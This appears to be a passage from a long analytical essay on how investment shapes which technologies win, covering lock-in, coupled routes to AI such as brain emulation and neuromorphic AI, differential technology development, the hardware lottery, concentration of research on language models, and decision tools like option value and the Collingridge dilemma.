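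MacAskill applies the first test even to human extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change which species has a civilisation, rather than whether one exists.

The usual reason to expect differences to fade is that they nearly always have. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He expects human society to settle too, partly because of technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered essentially everything it could. After that, no new invention would upset existing arrangements. If he is right, technological maturity would remove differences in what people can do, but might preserve differences in what they actually do and who decides.

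He also describes how a temporary advantage could become permanent. A world government that is secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for twenty more, then for forty, and so on. If it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and that chance halves in each later one, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10%, it would be certain to lose power eventually.

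Technologies rarely become so entrenched. The makers of design A may become better at defending it, but the makers of B improve too, and in the main estimates from the car patent data, the effect of a single push faded within years or decades. MacAskill's mechanisms mostly concern power and values, and many depend on very advanced AI. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, but this is his personal judgement. For an ordinary choice between two designs, it is more reasonable to assume the effect will fade unless something specific, such as a shared standard, sustains it.

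### What each claim of inevitability rules out

| Claim | Effects of investing now that it rules out | Effects that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build a prototype sooner or later | Whether the technology ever exists | When it exists, how good it becomes and whether people adopt it |
| People will obtain every important basic capability if development continues | Whether people ever have the capability, as long as development continues | Which design provides it, when and in what order, and whether it comes before development stops |
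| Several other inventors are close to the same result | Whether the invention exists a few years from now | Its details, and who controls it at first |
| Nobody can give up a technology with a quick, overwhelming advantage | Whether anyone develops technologies of that kind | When they arrive, and all effects on technologies with good substitutes or slow benefits |
| One design will win in the end, whichever gets early support | Which design people use in the long run | Which design they use until then |
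| The same technologies will come in the same order and in the same way, whatever anyone does | Nearly everything except the date | How soon people get the benefits and the harms |

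## Does backing one route to a capability close off the others?

Even if the completion conjecture is right and people will eventually obtain a capability, funding one route to it can change the prospects of the others. It may draw money and staff away from them or produce knowledge that helps them.

### Starving and feeding

Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that the Manhattan Project changed the direction of physics for decades. Nuclear and particle physics received enormous funding after the war, while fields such as fluid dynamics got comparatively little. Mabrok also argues that the Cold War powers built so much around chemical rockets that ion drives and solar sails stayed marginal for decades, although in theory they were better for some missions. These cases do not prove that the neglected fields would have done better without the Manhattan Project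 or the investment in chemical rockets, because a smaller share of a larger budget can still be more money.

Suppose 100 engineers work on power station design A and 100 on design B. A government programme for A then hires 30 of B's engineers and trains 40 new ones. If nothing that A's engineers learn applies to B, B loses 30% of its research. If half of it applies, B has the equivalent of 155 engineers (70 of its own and half of A's 170), up from 150 before the programme.

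Without the 40 new engineers, B would have been worse off, because it loses a full engineer's work and gets back only half for each engineer who moves to A. A programme that brings in new people is therefore less likely to close off the alternatives than one that recruits from them. The car patent data suggest that clean technology lost more than it gained from neighbouring firms' work on dirty technology.

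### Technology coupling

Two technologies are coupled if developing one tends to bring about the other. Coupling causes trouble when people want only one of them.

Bostrom's example is whole brain emulation, a detailed working copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he describes how technicians might preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them under microscopes. Software would then turn the images into a map of the connections between brain cells, and a powerful computer would run the map together with models of how each type of cell behaves.

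Long before anyone could emulate a whole brain, researchers would probably have learned enough about the brain to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying all of it. Bostrom considers this worse than AI designed from first principles, because the makers of neuromorphic AI could succeed without really understanding what they had built. Funding emulation might therefore lead to a kind of AI that the funders would have wanted to avoid.

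Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared three routes to AI that matches humans in most or all respects:

- **De novo AI**, which programmers design from scratch. It needs AI research and computer hardware.
- **Neuromorphic AI**, which needs neuroscience and hardware.
- **Brain emulation**, which needs neuroscience, probably more hardware, and nanoscale neural probes. These would be tiny devices that record what happens inside the cells of a living brain.

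Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous of these, because it would be too messy for its makers to give it the values they wanted and too unlike a person to have human compassion.

They differ over the other two. Bostrom points out that de novo AI would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so people who developed emulation first would still face a second dangerous transition. Suppose de novo AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster if ordinary humans develop it, and emulation carries a separate risk of 4%. If emulation comes first and the later risk stays at 20%, the total risk is about 23%, which is worse than going straight to de novo AI. If emulated people could cut the later risk to 6%, the total would be about 10%. In this example, emulation is the safer first step if emulated people can get the later risk below about 17%.

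Eth expects them to do so, because society could copy careful and ethical people, who might think roughly 1,000 times faster than we do. But Eth also discusses economist Robin Hanson's picture of a world full of emulated workers, where employers choose the most profitable copies and stiff competition might lead firms to neglect safety.

### The case for neural probes

Neuroscience in general helps both brain-based routes, emulation and neuromorphic AI. Probes should help emulation more, because copying one person's brain requires details from inside its cells, while neuromorphic AI may need only general principles.

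Eth accepts that probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI, but thinks they could still make neuromorphic AI less likely to come first. Neuromorphic AI and emulation depend on similar knowledge, so they would probably arrive close together, and a small push can change which comes first. De novo AI depends on different knowledge and would probably arrive at quite a different time, so the same push is less likely to change whether neuromorphic AI arrives before it.

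The table illustrates this with invented figures. In it, the total risk of disaster is 20% if de novo AI comes first, 40% if neuromorphic AI does, and 10% if emulation does.

| Extra funding goes to | De novo AI first | Neuromorphic AI first | Emulation first | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 32% | 8% | 26% |
| Neuroscience in general | 50% | 40% | 10% | 27% |
| Neural probes | 55% | 27% | 18% | 24% |

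Funding neuroscience in general makes emulation more likely to come first, but it also makes disaster more likely, because it helps neuromorphic AI more. Funding probes raises the chance that some brain-based AI comes first from 40% to 45%, but neuromorphic AI's share of those cases falls from 80% to 60%. If that share fell only to 75%, the risk of disaster would be the same as without the extra funding. The case for probes therefore depends on how much more they help emulation than they help neuromorphic AI, which nobody has measured.

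The answer also depends on whether brain emulation needs probes at all. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that many automated microscopes, together with laboratory experiments on brain cells, might be enough. Eth doubts this because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, which may behave differently outside a living brain.

Events since 2017 have weakened the practical case. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's argument, notes that promoting emulation makes more sense if emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time. AI based little on detailed study of the brain has since advanced much further than emulation, so more money for probes would now be unlikely to change which comes first.

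### Differential technology development

Funding probes to change which kind of AI arrives first would be an example of differential technology development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

Sandberg distinguishes protective technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, such as carbon capture at a power station, from those that defend people against it, such as seat belts. Other protective technologies replace the dangerous one, as solar power can replace coal. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total shipped, so early support for them also made fossil fuels less competitive. Cryptographers are likewise trying to prepare for a danger early, by developing encryption that future quantum computers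 could not break.

Speeding up the protective technology is usually easier than slowing the dangerous one. If ten people work on a safeguard and a thousand on the technology it guards against, adding one person to the safeguard increases that work by 10%, but persuading one person to leave the dangerous field reduces the work there by only 0.1%. Eth adds that the people who leave would tend to be the most concerned about safety. A ban would also require nearly everyone to comply, while one willing funder is enough to support a safeguard.

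The main difficulty is predicting how one technology will affect other technologies. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg reports that officials told Ufimtsev the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it openly. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers.

Experts can also disagree about a technology they understand well. Nielsen points out that many analysts thought President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would have made nuclear war more likely, because a country that no longer feared retaliation would have been freer to strike first.

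Judgements about which technologies are protective can change quickly. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would consider work on superintelligence protective. Coupling is another problem, because research on a safeguard can also speed up the danger. Nielsen and others have argued that some AI safety work has plausibly done this.

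A technology's effects are sometimes easier to predict. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg concludes that the strategy works best when the safeguard acts directly on the danger, and worst for general-purpose technologies with many indirect effects. The strategy therefore supports funding flame-retardant building materials more strongly than funding faster computers. Nielsen recommends that several independent groups regularly reassess whether a technology is still protective. That seems right, but a reassessment may come too late to change much if the technology is already entrenched.

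### The hardware lottery

Investment in one technology can also unintentionally determine whether another succeeds. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people write, first lost this lottery and then won it. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the 1980s, but the approach took about three more decades to gain wide acceptance. Training a large network means multiplying huge grids of numbers, and the general-purpose processors of the time did this badly. The popular programming languages for AI, LISP and Prolog, also suited the rival approach based on logical rules.

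The solution came from graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed to draw images for video games. Drawing images involves doing many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers found that the same chips were good at training neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. People who bought games had therefore helped to pay for the development of chips that greatly advanced AI.

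Chips designed for today's neural networks may hold back ideas that need a different kind of calculation. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other chips built to multiply grids of numbers. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so manufacturers preferred to design for methods that already had many users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, a way of generating text that might be better than the current one but lacks efficient hardware.

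Suiting the available chips is also a merit. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that today's leading designs match GPUs exceptionally well, which is why they keep improving as developers make them larger. A developer choosing a design this year should value that fit, but a government can't tell from it how the same designs would compare with rivals that had chips of their own.

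GPUs have become hard to displace. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they keep their position even where competing chips match or beat their specifications, because developers rely on the software NVIDIA has built around them. However, many proposed successors to today's leading AI also run on GPUs, so the dominance of GPUs does not put them at a disadvantage.

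### How concentrated is AI on language models?

Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey that used one such model to classify papers, found that by late 2024 these models were the subject of 75% of the papers at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and over 30% of a broader sample of preprints.

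The change was fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that the number of papers at the same conference with "large language models" as a topic rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were shifting research priorities across 77 leading computer science conferences.

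These figures probably overstate how much other work has disappeared. A researcher who once built a translation system may now use a language model to translate, so their papers count under a different topic even though the purpose is the same. About a third of the papers on language models deal with the models' limitations, which may help people looking for something better.

Investment is harder to break down by technique. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 and went mostly to a few countries, companies and deals. But one company can pay for several approaches. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all worked on world models as well as language models. World models learn to predict how an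 environment will change, for example when a robot pushes a cup.

New companies have also raised large sums for alternatives. According to Transformer, the world-model companies World Labs and AMI Labs each raised at least $1 billion. Ineffable Intelligence, which wants AI to learn by trial and error without imitating people, raised over $1 billion before it had a product. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with explicit logical rules, raised only $13.5 million.

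World-model companies in China raised more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to *世界是个什么模型？* ("What kind of model is the world?") (张, 2026). Around 100 companies said they were working on world models, but a partner at a leading investment firm thought that at most five start-ups were really training them from scratch. Some of the others had only relabelled their existing products. The total therefore overstates how much money went into this alternative route.

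That enthusiasm soon faded. *资本正在撤离“世界模型”* ("Capital is withdrawing from world models"; 衡, 2026) reported in November that leading funds were willing to back only a handful of these projects.

### Crowding out or winning on merit?

One explanation for the dominance of language models is that they are crowding out their rivals. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that shared tools and tests have given language models momentum and narrowed the search for alternatives. "Homogeneity kills research," they write. DeepMind's history fits this account. The company had concentrated on learning by trial and error, but changed course to catch up after OpenAI's success with ChatGPT. (Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, started AMI Labs, so he stands to gain if investors agree.)

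Goldfeder and colleagues also think language models are inherently prone to accumulating errors, because they write one piece of text at a time and can go wrong at each step. If the chance of a mistake at each step is e, the chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% after 100 steps. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, but a model that writes a program can test it and fix what fails.

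The results from 2025 and 2026 favour the other explanation, that language models are ahead because they work better. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that scores on a leading programming test rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, and that several models now match or exceed human performance on doctoral-level science questions. The head of the world-model company Odyssey told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models were roughly as advanced as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

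Language models also started from behind. With only five ACL papers in 2022, they had a far smaller established research community than machine translation, but they still overtook it. An early lead cannot explain their success, although it helped that chips were already in use for earlier neural networks.

However, success after heavy investment does not show how a rival would have done with the same money. In the earlier example of learning by doing, design A became the cheaper power station only because the government had already built several. Language models probably got ahead on merit, but crowding out may explain part of their lead today, though how much is unknown.

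Work on language models also helps develop the alternatives. Many of the people who now run the rival companies were trained by working on language models, and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind Ineffable Intelligence, is an increasingly important part of training these models. Language models may even invent their own successors. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that this was possible but unlikely to happen soon, while others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. If the shorter timeline is right, investing in language models could be the fastest way to develop an alternative.

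### Evidence that would tell them apart

The best test would compare the approaches at equal cost. Suppose a language model scores 90% on some task after $10 billion of development, and a world model scores 40% after $100 million. If language models scored only 20% after their first $100 million, the world model may be behind mainly because it has had less funding. If they scored 70%, the world model is probably worse at the task. The comparison would have to account for the better chips and methods available to the newer approach, and the task should not be one that either approach's developers designed to suit their own work.

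Researchers could also study funding that did not depend on how promising a project seemed. For example, a foundation might receive forty good proposals for alternatives to language models and choose twenty by lottery. If the winners made much faster progress than the other twenty and attracted other funders, lack of money had been holding the alternatives back. If the winners soon stalled, the merit explanation would look stronger.

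The order of events is weaker evidence. 衡 reports that interest in world models cooled after investors had looked at dozens of projects and noticed the same problems in many of them, which suggests that they were responding to results. But many of those investors had rushed in for fear of missing the next big company, and 张 puts commercial use five to ten years away, so investors who leave after a few months have hardly given the technology a fair trial.

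Ideas that do not suit GPUs are the hardest to judge. To find out whether capsule networks failed only because they suit GPUs poorly, somebody would have to build a chip for them, and few companies would spend tens of millions of dollars on a chip for a method that nobody uses.

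## How should the effect enter a decision?

A funder who has estimated how an investment would change later development still has to decide whether that change is good or bad, which depends on what each technology would be worth to the people who end up with it.

### The calculation

The value of an investment is its direct net benefit plus the difference it makes to the expected value of what comes later. Suppose a government is considering a programme to build power stations of design A. The programme's direct net benefit, which is the value of the electricity minus all the costs, is $10 million. A later government will settle on either A or another design, B, and the programme raises the chance that it settles on A from 40% to 60%. By then, A will be worth $30 million and B $100 million.

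With the programme, the expected later value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100, or $58 million. Without it, the figure is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 100, or $72 million. The programme gains $10 million now and loses $14 million later, so its total value is −$4 million. If it changes only the chances, there is a quicker way to get the same answer:

10 + 0.2 × (30 − 100) = −4

Investment can also change what the technologies are worth. As Way and colleagues point out, buying a financial asset does not usually change its value, but investing in a technology often makes it cheaper. The full formula is therefore

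D + [p₁a₁ + (1 − p₁)b₁] − [p₀a₀ + (1 − p₀)b₀]

where D is the direct net benefit, p is the chance of A, and a and b are the later worth of A and B. The subscript 1 means "if we invest" and 0 means "if we do not".

| What the programme does, besides raising the chance of A from 40% to 60% | Later value with it ($ million) | Later value without it ($ million) | Total, including the direct $10 million |
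|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 58 | 72 | −4 |
| Raises A's worth from 30 to 60 | 76 | 72 | +14 |
| Raises A's worth from 30 to 60 and lowers B's from 100 to 90 | 72 | 72 | +10 |
| Nothing else, but B is worth only 20 | 26 | 24 | +12 |

A higher chance of later development is therefore not bad in itself. When the programme raises A's worth to $60 million, people become more likely to end up with A, the worse design, but the improvement in A more than makes up for this. The programme would break even if it raised A's worth to about $37 million. If B is worth only $20 million, making A more likely is an advantage.

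The calculation must include every possible outcome. Suppose the country would have a 10% chance of ending up with neither design without the programme, and that half of A's extra 20 percentage points come from preventing this. The other half come from a lower chance of B. The programme's later loss is then only $4 million, and its total value is +$6 million. The probabilities should also reflect how rivals would respond and whether later governments would choose well.

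If there will be several later decisions, the formula needs a term for each. In the first section's example of successive governments, choosing A over B raised the chance of A by 30 percentage points for the second government, 9 for the third and less than 3 for the fourth. If A is worth $100 million less than B under each government, the increases across all later governments cost about $43 million in total, ignoring interest. Under the rule that nobody switches after two matching choices, the increase settled at 48 points, so the cost would approach $48 million per government.

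*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) combines persistence and contingency, introduced in an earlier section, with significance, the average value of a result per unit of time. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency*, a commentary on MacAskill's work, treats contingency as a percentage of the time the result lasts. Suppose design A will provide $2 million a year for 50 years, but without funding, somebody else would have developed it ten years later. The decision to fund it adds 10 of the 50 years, or 20%, so its later value is $20 million of the $100 million total.

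### Cause and evidence

The probabilities in the formula must describe what the investment would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying makes him more likely to pass. A funder would make the same mistake by arguing that money for A is wasted if somebody will develop A anyway, and also wasted if nobody will.

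The opposite mistake is to treat a sign of success as a cause of it. In the earlier example of funding records, technologies with early funding were 36 percentage points more likely to get later funding, although the early funding had no effect. If the government used those 36 points as the effect in the calculation above, it would value its programme at about −$15 million. If the programme had no effect on later choices, it would be worth its direct benefit of $10 million.

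One way to avoid this mistake is to separate what the decision can influence from what it cannot. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed calculating an act's expected value separately for each possible state of the things the person cannot influence, then averaging the results. A technology's underlying promise is one of those things. Suppose early funding raises the chance of later funding by 10 percentage points, whether or not a technology is promising.

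| | With early funding | Without early funding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising technologies | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Other technologies | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| All technologies in the record | 78% | 32% | 46 points |

The last row shows a much bigger difference because 80% of the technologies with early funding were promising, compared with 20% of the rest. Only the 10 points belong in the formula.

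Some philosophers deny that the probabilities have to be causal. According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, even if the act does not cause that outcome. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A person may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing £1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put £1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

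If the person is 95% confident in the prediction, the evidential value is £950,000 for taking only the closed box and £51,000 for taking both, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. But the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so taking both always brings £1,000 more. Philosophers have argued about this for over 50 years without consensus.

Most funding decisions do not depend on who is right. A funder that has already studied design A's prospects learns little more about them from its own decision to invest. The dispute matters more when several funders think alike. If ten similar foundations face the same choice, one foundation's decision to fund A is good evidence that the others will fund it too, even if it doesn't influence them. Under causal decision theory, a foundation should ignore that evidence when working out what its own grant would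 achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperation in a similar case "auspicious but not efficacious".

### Counting each benefit once

Suppose the government's $10 million of direct benefit includes $4 million for the lower cost of future stations. If the rise in A's later worth from $30 million to $60 million also includes that saving, it has been counted twice, and the programme is worth $10 million in total, not $14 million. A simple way to avoid this is to count everything before the later government's choice as direct benefit and everything after it as later value. The saving then counts only if the later government chooses A.

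Dependence can cause a more serious error. Suppose that once the country relies on A, changing the grid to suit B would cost $20 million. A still produces the same electricity as before, but B's net worth falls from $100 million to $80 million, and the programme's total value is −$12 million. Treating the $20 million as an increase in A's value would wrongly give a total of +$8 million.

Funders can also double-count a benefit. If a technology needs grants from two foundations, each can truthfully say that nobody would have developed it without its grant. If each then claims the technology's full value, their claims add up to twice that value.

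### Irreversible choices

So far, the government has had to choose immediately. If it can wait and learn more, it should also consider option value, the extra value of keeping later choices open until it knows more. The classic argument is in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

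Suppose the government could flood a valley to make a reservoir for hydropower. The reservoir would be worth $50 million in this period and $50 million in the next. If left unflooded, the valley would be worth $30 million in this period. In the next, it would have a 40% chance of being worth $120 million, perhaps because somebody finds a medically useful plant there, and a 60% chance of being worth $10 million. The government will learn which value is correct before the next period begins, but it can never restore a flooded valley.

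| Choice now | This period ($ million) | Next period, on average ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Commit to preserving it for ever | 30 | 54 | 84 |
| Wait and then decide | 30 | 78 | 108 |

A government that waits will keep the valley if it turns out to be worth $120 million and flood it otherwise. The average for the next period is therefore 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 50, or $78 million. A government that considered only the first two choices would flood the valley at once. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had ignored the possibility of learning more before deciding.

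The result depends on learning and irreversibility. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth only $84 million, and it should flood the valley now. If it could restore the valley free of charge, it should also flood it now. Doing so would be worth $128 million, because the government would get the reservoir's $50 million in this period and could still choose in the next. The result does not depend on any dislike of risk, since all these figures are averages.

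Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the valley will be worth either $135 million or nothing, with the same chances as before, its average worth is still $54 million. Flooding is still worth $100 million, but waiting is now worth $114 million. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, proves a general version of this result. It adds that uncertainty can raise the value of a small pilot with limited losses, so uncertainty may be a reason to experiment.

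In the example, the government also gives up $20 million in this period by waiting to flood the valley. If the reservoir were worth $60 million in this period instead of $50 million, flooding at once would be slightly better than waiting.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from the OECD, points out that a government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it cannot recover, but allows warming it may be unable to undo. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action is better if learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

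There are two ways to measure the value of the option. Waiting is worth $8 million more than flooding at once. Once the government has decided not to flood the valley yet, what it will learn is worth $24 million, the difference between $108 million and $84 million. Fisher treated the two measures as equivalent, but Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) distinguishes the value of learning if the valley is preserved from the net value of preserving it.

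The $108 million already includes what the government gains by learning, so adding either figure to it would count that benefit twice. The OECD warns that studies often make this mistake. Its chapter cites research on forests in Costa Rica which found that option value mattered much less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits properly. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75% of what people would pay on average. Option value can therefore be large, but analysts have to estimate it for each case.

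### How research creates and destroys options

A technology may decline if nobody works on it, because its engineers retire and its suppliers close, whereas a valley usually stays as it is if nobody touches it. Doing nothing can therefore destroy an option, and research can preserve or create one.

Suppose that in twenty years design A will be worth $60 million, while design B will be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances. If B is available and the government knows B's worth before choosing, the government will get $100 million half the time and $60 million otherwise, an average of $80 million. If B is unavailable, it will get $60 million. Keeping B available is therefore worth $20 million, even though B's average worth of $50 million is lower than A's. A $5 million research programme would be worth funding if B would otherwise disappear.

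If funding A draws away so many of B's engineers that B has a 30% chance of disappearing, the funding reduces option value by $6 million. The government should include this loss in the expected later value of investing in A. If nobody could learn B's worth before choosing, the loss would be zero, because the later government would choose A anyway.

Another way to prepare for bad news about the leading technology is to improve it until its benefits would exceed its harm. Gans models two technologies whose harms are uncertain, and finds that this can be better than supporting the alternative. Suppose each successful round of research adds $10 million to a technology's value, and a harmful technology causes $15 million of damage. People discover that the leader is harmful after it has had one success. Using it then would lose $5 million, but after another success it would bring a net gain of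 $5 million.

B has not yet had a success, and nobody knows whether it is harmful. If it has a 20% chance of being harmful, one success would make it worth $7 million on average, so research should favour B. If the chance is 40%, one success would make B worth only $4 million on average. Research should then favour A even though A is known to be harmful, which Gans calls "doubling down".

Scientists and firms in this model can switch technologies freely between periods. In reality, more work on A could make it harder to return to B, which would weaken the case for putting more money into A. The model still shows that funding the alternative does not always increase flexibility.

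### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting works well in the valley example because the government's power to choose does not shrink while it learns. Power over a technology often does shrink. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge observed that people can change a technology most easily when it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

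A government can change the probabilities in the formula most when it knows least about what A and B will be worth. Suppose A is equally likely to be worth $70 million more than B or $70 million less. A decision now can move the chance of A by 20 percentage points in either direction. In ten years the government will know which design is better, but will be able to move the chance by only 5 points. Waiting until then has an expected value of 0.05 × $70 million, or $3.5 million.

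If a study could identify the better design now with 75% accuracy, acting on it would be worth 0.2 × 70 × (0.75 − 0.25), or $7 million, before the cost of the study. In this example, acting now is better than waiting if the study's accuracy is above 62.5%. An early assessment may therefore be worth more than full knowledge that arrives too late, even if the assessment is fairly unreliable.

Some effects of a technology appear only when people use it. In Gans's model, people learn about harm this way, so it can be worth adopting a technology for the information even when its expected harm exceeds its immediate benefit. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that when society can learn about risks over time, it should adopt a new technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. This limits the damage if the technology proves harmful, and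 may also give people less time to become dependent on it before they know its effects.

Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. Suppose a large power station is worth $100 million if it is the right choice and loses $60 million if it is not, while a group of small stations is worth $90 million if right and loses $10 million if wrong. The small stations are the better choice if the chance of a mistake is more than one in six. He thought technologies were hardest to correct when they came in large units, took a long time to build, cost a lot upfront and needed specialised infrastructure.

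He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand then grows as forecast. A government using the formula should therefore check whether its estimate of A's later worth assumes demand that the investment would create.

Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have more say, but that he did not explain how to identify them or make sure they had any influence.

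The dilemma is often less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology may cause harm in a familiar way. Regulators do not need decades of experience with a new factory process to know what its pollutants will do. It also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, because their operators could build in several layers of protection before anyone fully understood how the systems might fail. It predicts more trouble from harms that arise in unfamiliar ways or depend on how people respond to a technology, and from technologies with broad, poorly defined uses.

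But controlling a technology's harms is easier than replacing the technology. A country can make its light-water reactors very safe and still find it difficult to switch to another design.

People use option value to argue for opposite policies on AI. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* compares the freedom to regulate later to a financial option, and argues that governments should often wait to see where problems arise. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that if AI could transform society, the case for radical efforts to keep governments' options open is overwhelmingly strong. Waiting to pass a law keeps the choice of law open, but it preserves the power to change the technology only if the technology doesn't become entrenched in the meantime. Governments can often repeal a bad law, though the law may also create groups with an interest in defending it. The case for waiting is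 therefore strongest when a technology is spreading slowly and its harms are easy to reverse.

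## Is it better to back one technology or several?

Continuing to develop an alternative uses money that could have improved the leading technology. Economists who have modelled this choice give conflicting advice, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn what a technology is worth and whether it does harm.

### A planner who experiments

Nobody controls the choices in Arthur's model, so a bad outcome can easily be blamed on the market. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan 1991) instead has a single planner make every choice. The planner repeatedly chooses between two technologies of unknown merit that improve with use. This is a version of the two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must decide how long to test one machine before settling on the other.

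In a simplified example, a government builds one power station in each period, using either design A or design B. A station of design A is always worth $30 million. Design B is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is flawed, its stations never work. If it is sound, each station has a 50% chance of working and being worth $100 million, so its average value is $50 million, more than a station of design A. The government gives each period 90% of the weight of the one before.

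A town that cared only about its own station would never try B, because an untested B is worth only $25 million on average. The planner should try it, since one success would prove that B is sound and improve every later choice.

The best policy is to give each technology a score, called the Gittins index, and use the one with the higher score. The score is the guaranteed payment per period that would make the planner indifferent between taking the payment now and trying the technology first, with the option of switching to the payment later. If p is the chance that B is sound, B's score in millions of dollars is 275p/(1 + 4.5p).

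| Failed trials of B so far | Chance that B is sound | B's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $42 million | $30 million |
| 1 | 33% | $37 million | $30 million |
| 2 | 20% | $29 million | $30 million |

After B fails twice, the planner should build A from then on, because a third trial of B would lose about $2 million on average. But even when B is the better design, it has a 25% chance of failing twice in a row, in which case the best possible policy abandons it for good. The planner learns nothing about B from building A and therefore never discovers the mistake.

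The policy is still worth following because its expected value is about $351 million, compared with $300 million for building only A. Cowan likewise found that, in general, central control can raise the expected value, but one technology still comes to dominate and may not be the best. Patience reduces this risk without removing it. A planner who gave each period 95% of the weight of the one before would allow a third trial, and would abandon a sound B only 12.5% of the time.

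The mistake is harder to undo if A improves with use. Suppose a new study raises the chance that B is sound from 20% to 40%, which raises B's score to $39 million. The planner should try B again if A is still worth $30 million, but not if experience has raised A's worth to $40 million, even though a sound B would still be better.

An outside funder can make a large difference when the planner gives up. If a foundation pays for a third trial of B, the chance that the country ends up using B rises from zero to 10%.

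### Learning against uncertainty

A government can also divide its orders between two designs. Way and colleagues treated this as a portfolio problem, like dividing savings between different shares. Their two technologies follow Wright's law, but a random shock also moves the cost of each. The planner must meet a fixed demand and chooses the mix that minimises

expected cost + λ × variance of cost

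where λ measures how much the planner dislikes uncertainty.

Suppose ten stations of each design already exist, a station of either design now costs $100 million, and the country needs twenty more. Both designs have a learning rate of 29%, and random shocks typically move a design's cost by 30%. The model applies one cost to all stations of a design built in the period, based on the total number of that design built by the end. That cost is $58 million a station if all twenty have the same design, but $71 million if the government builds ten of each.

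| Plan | Expected total cost | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
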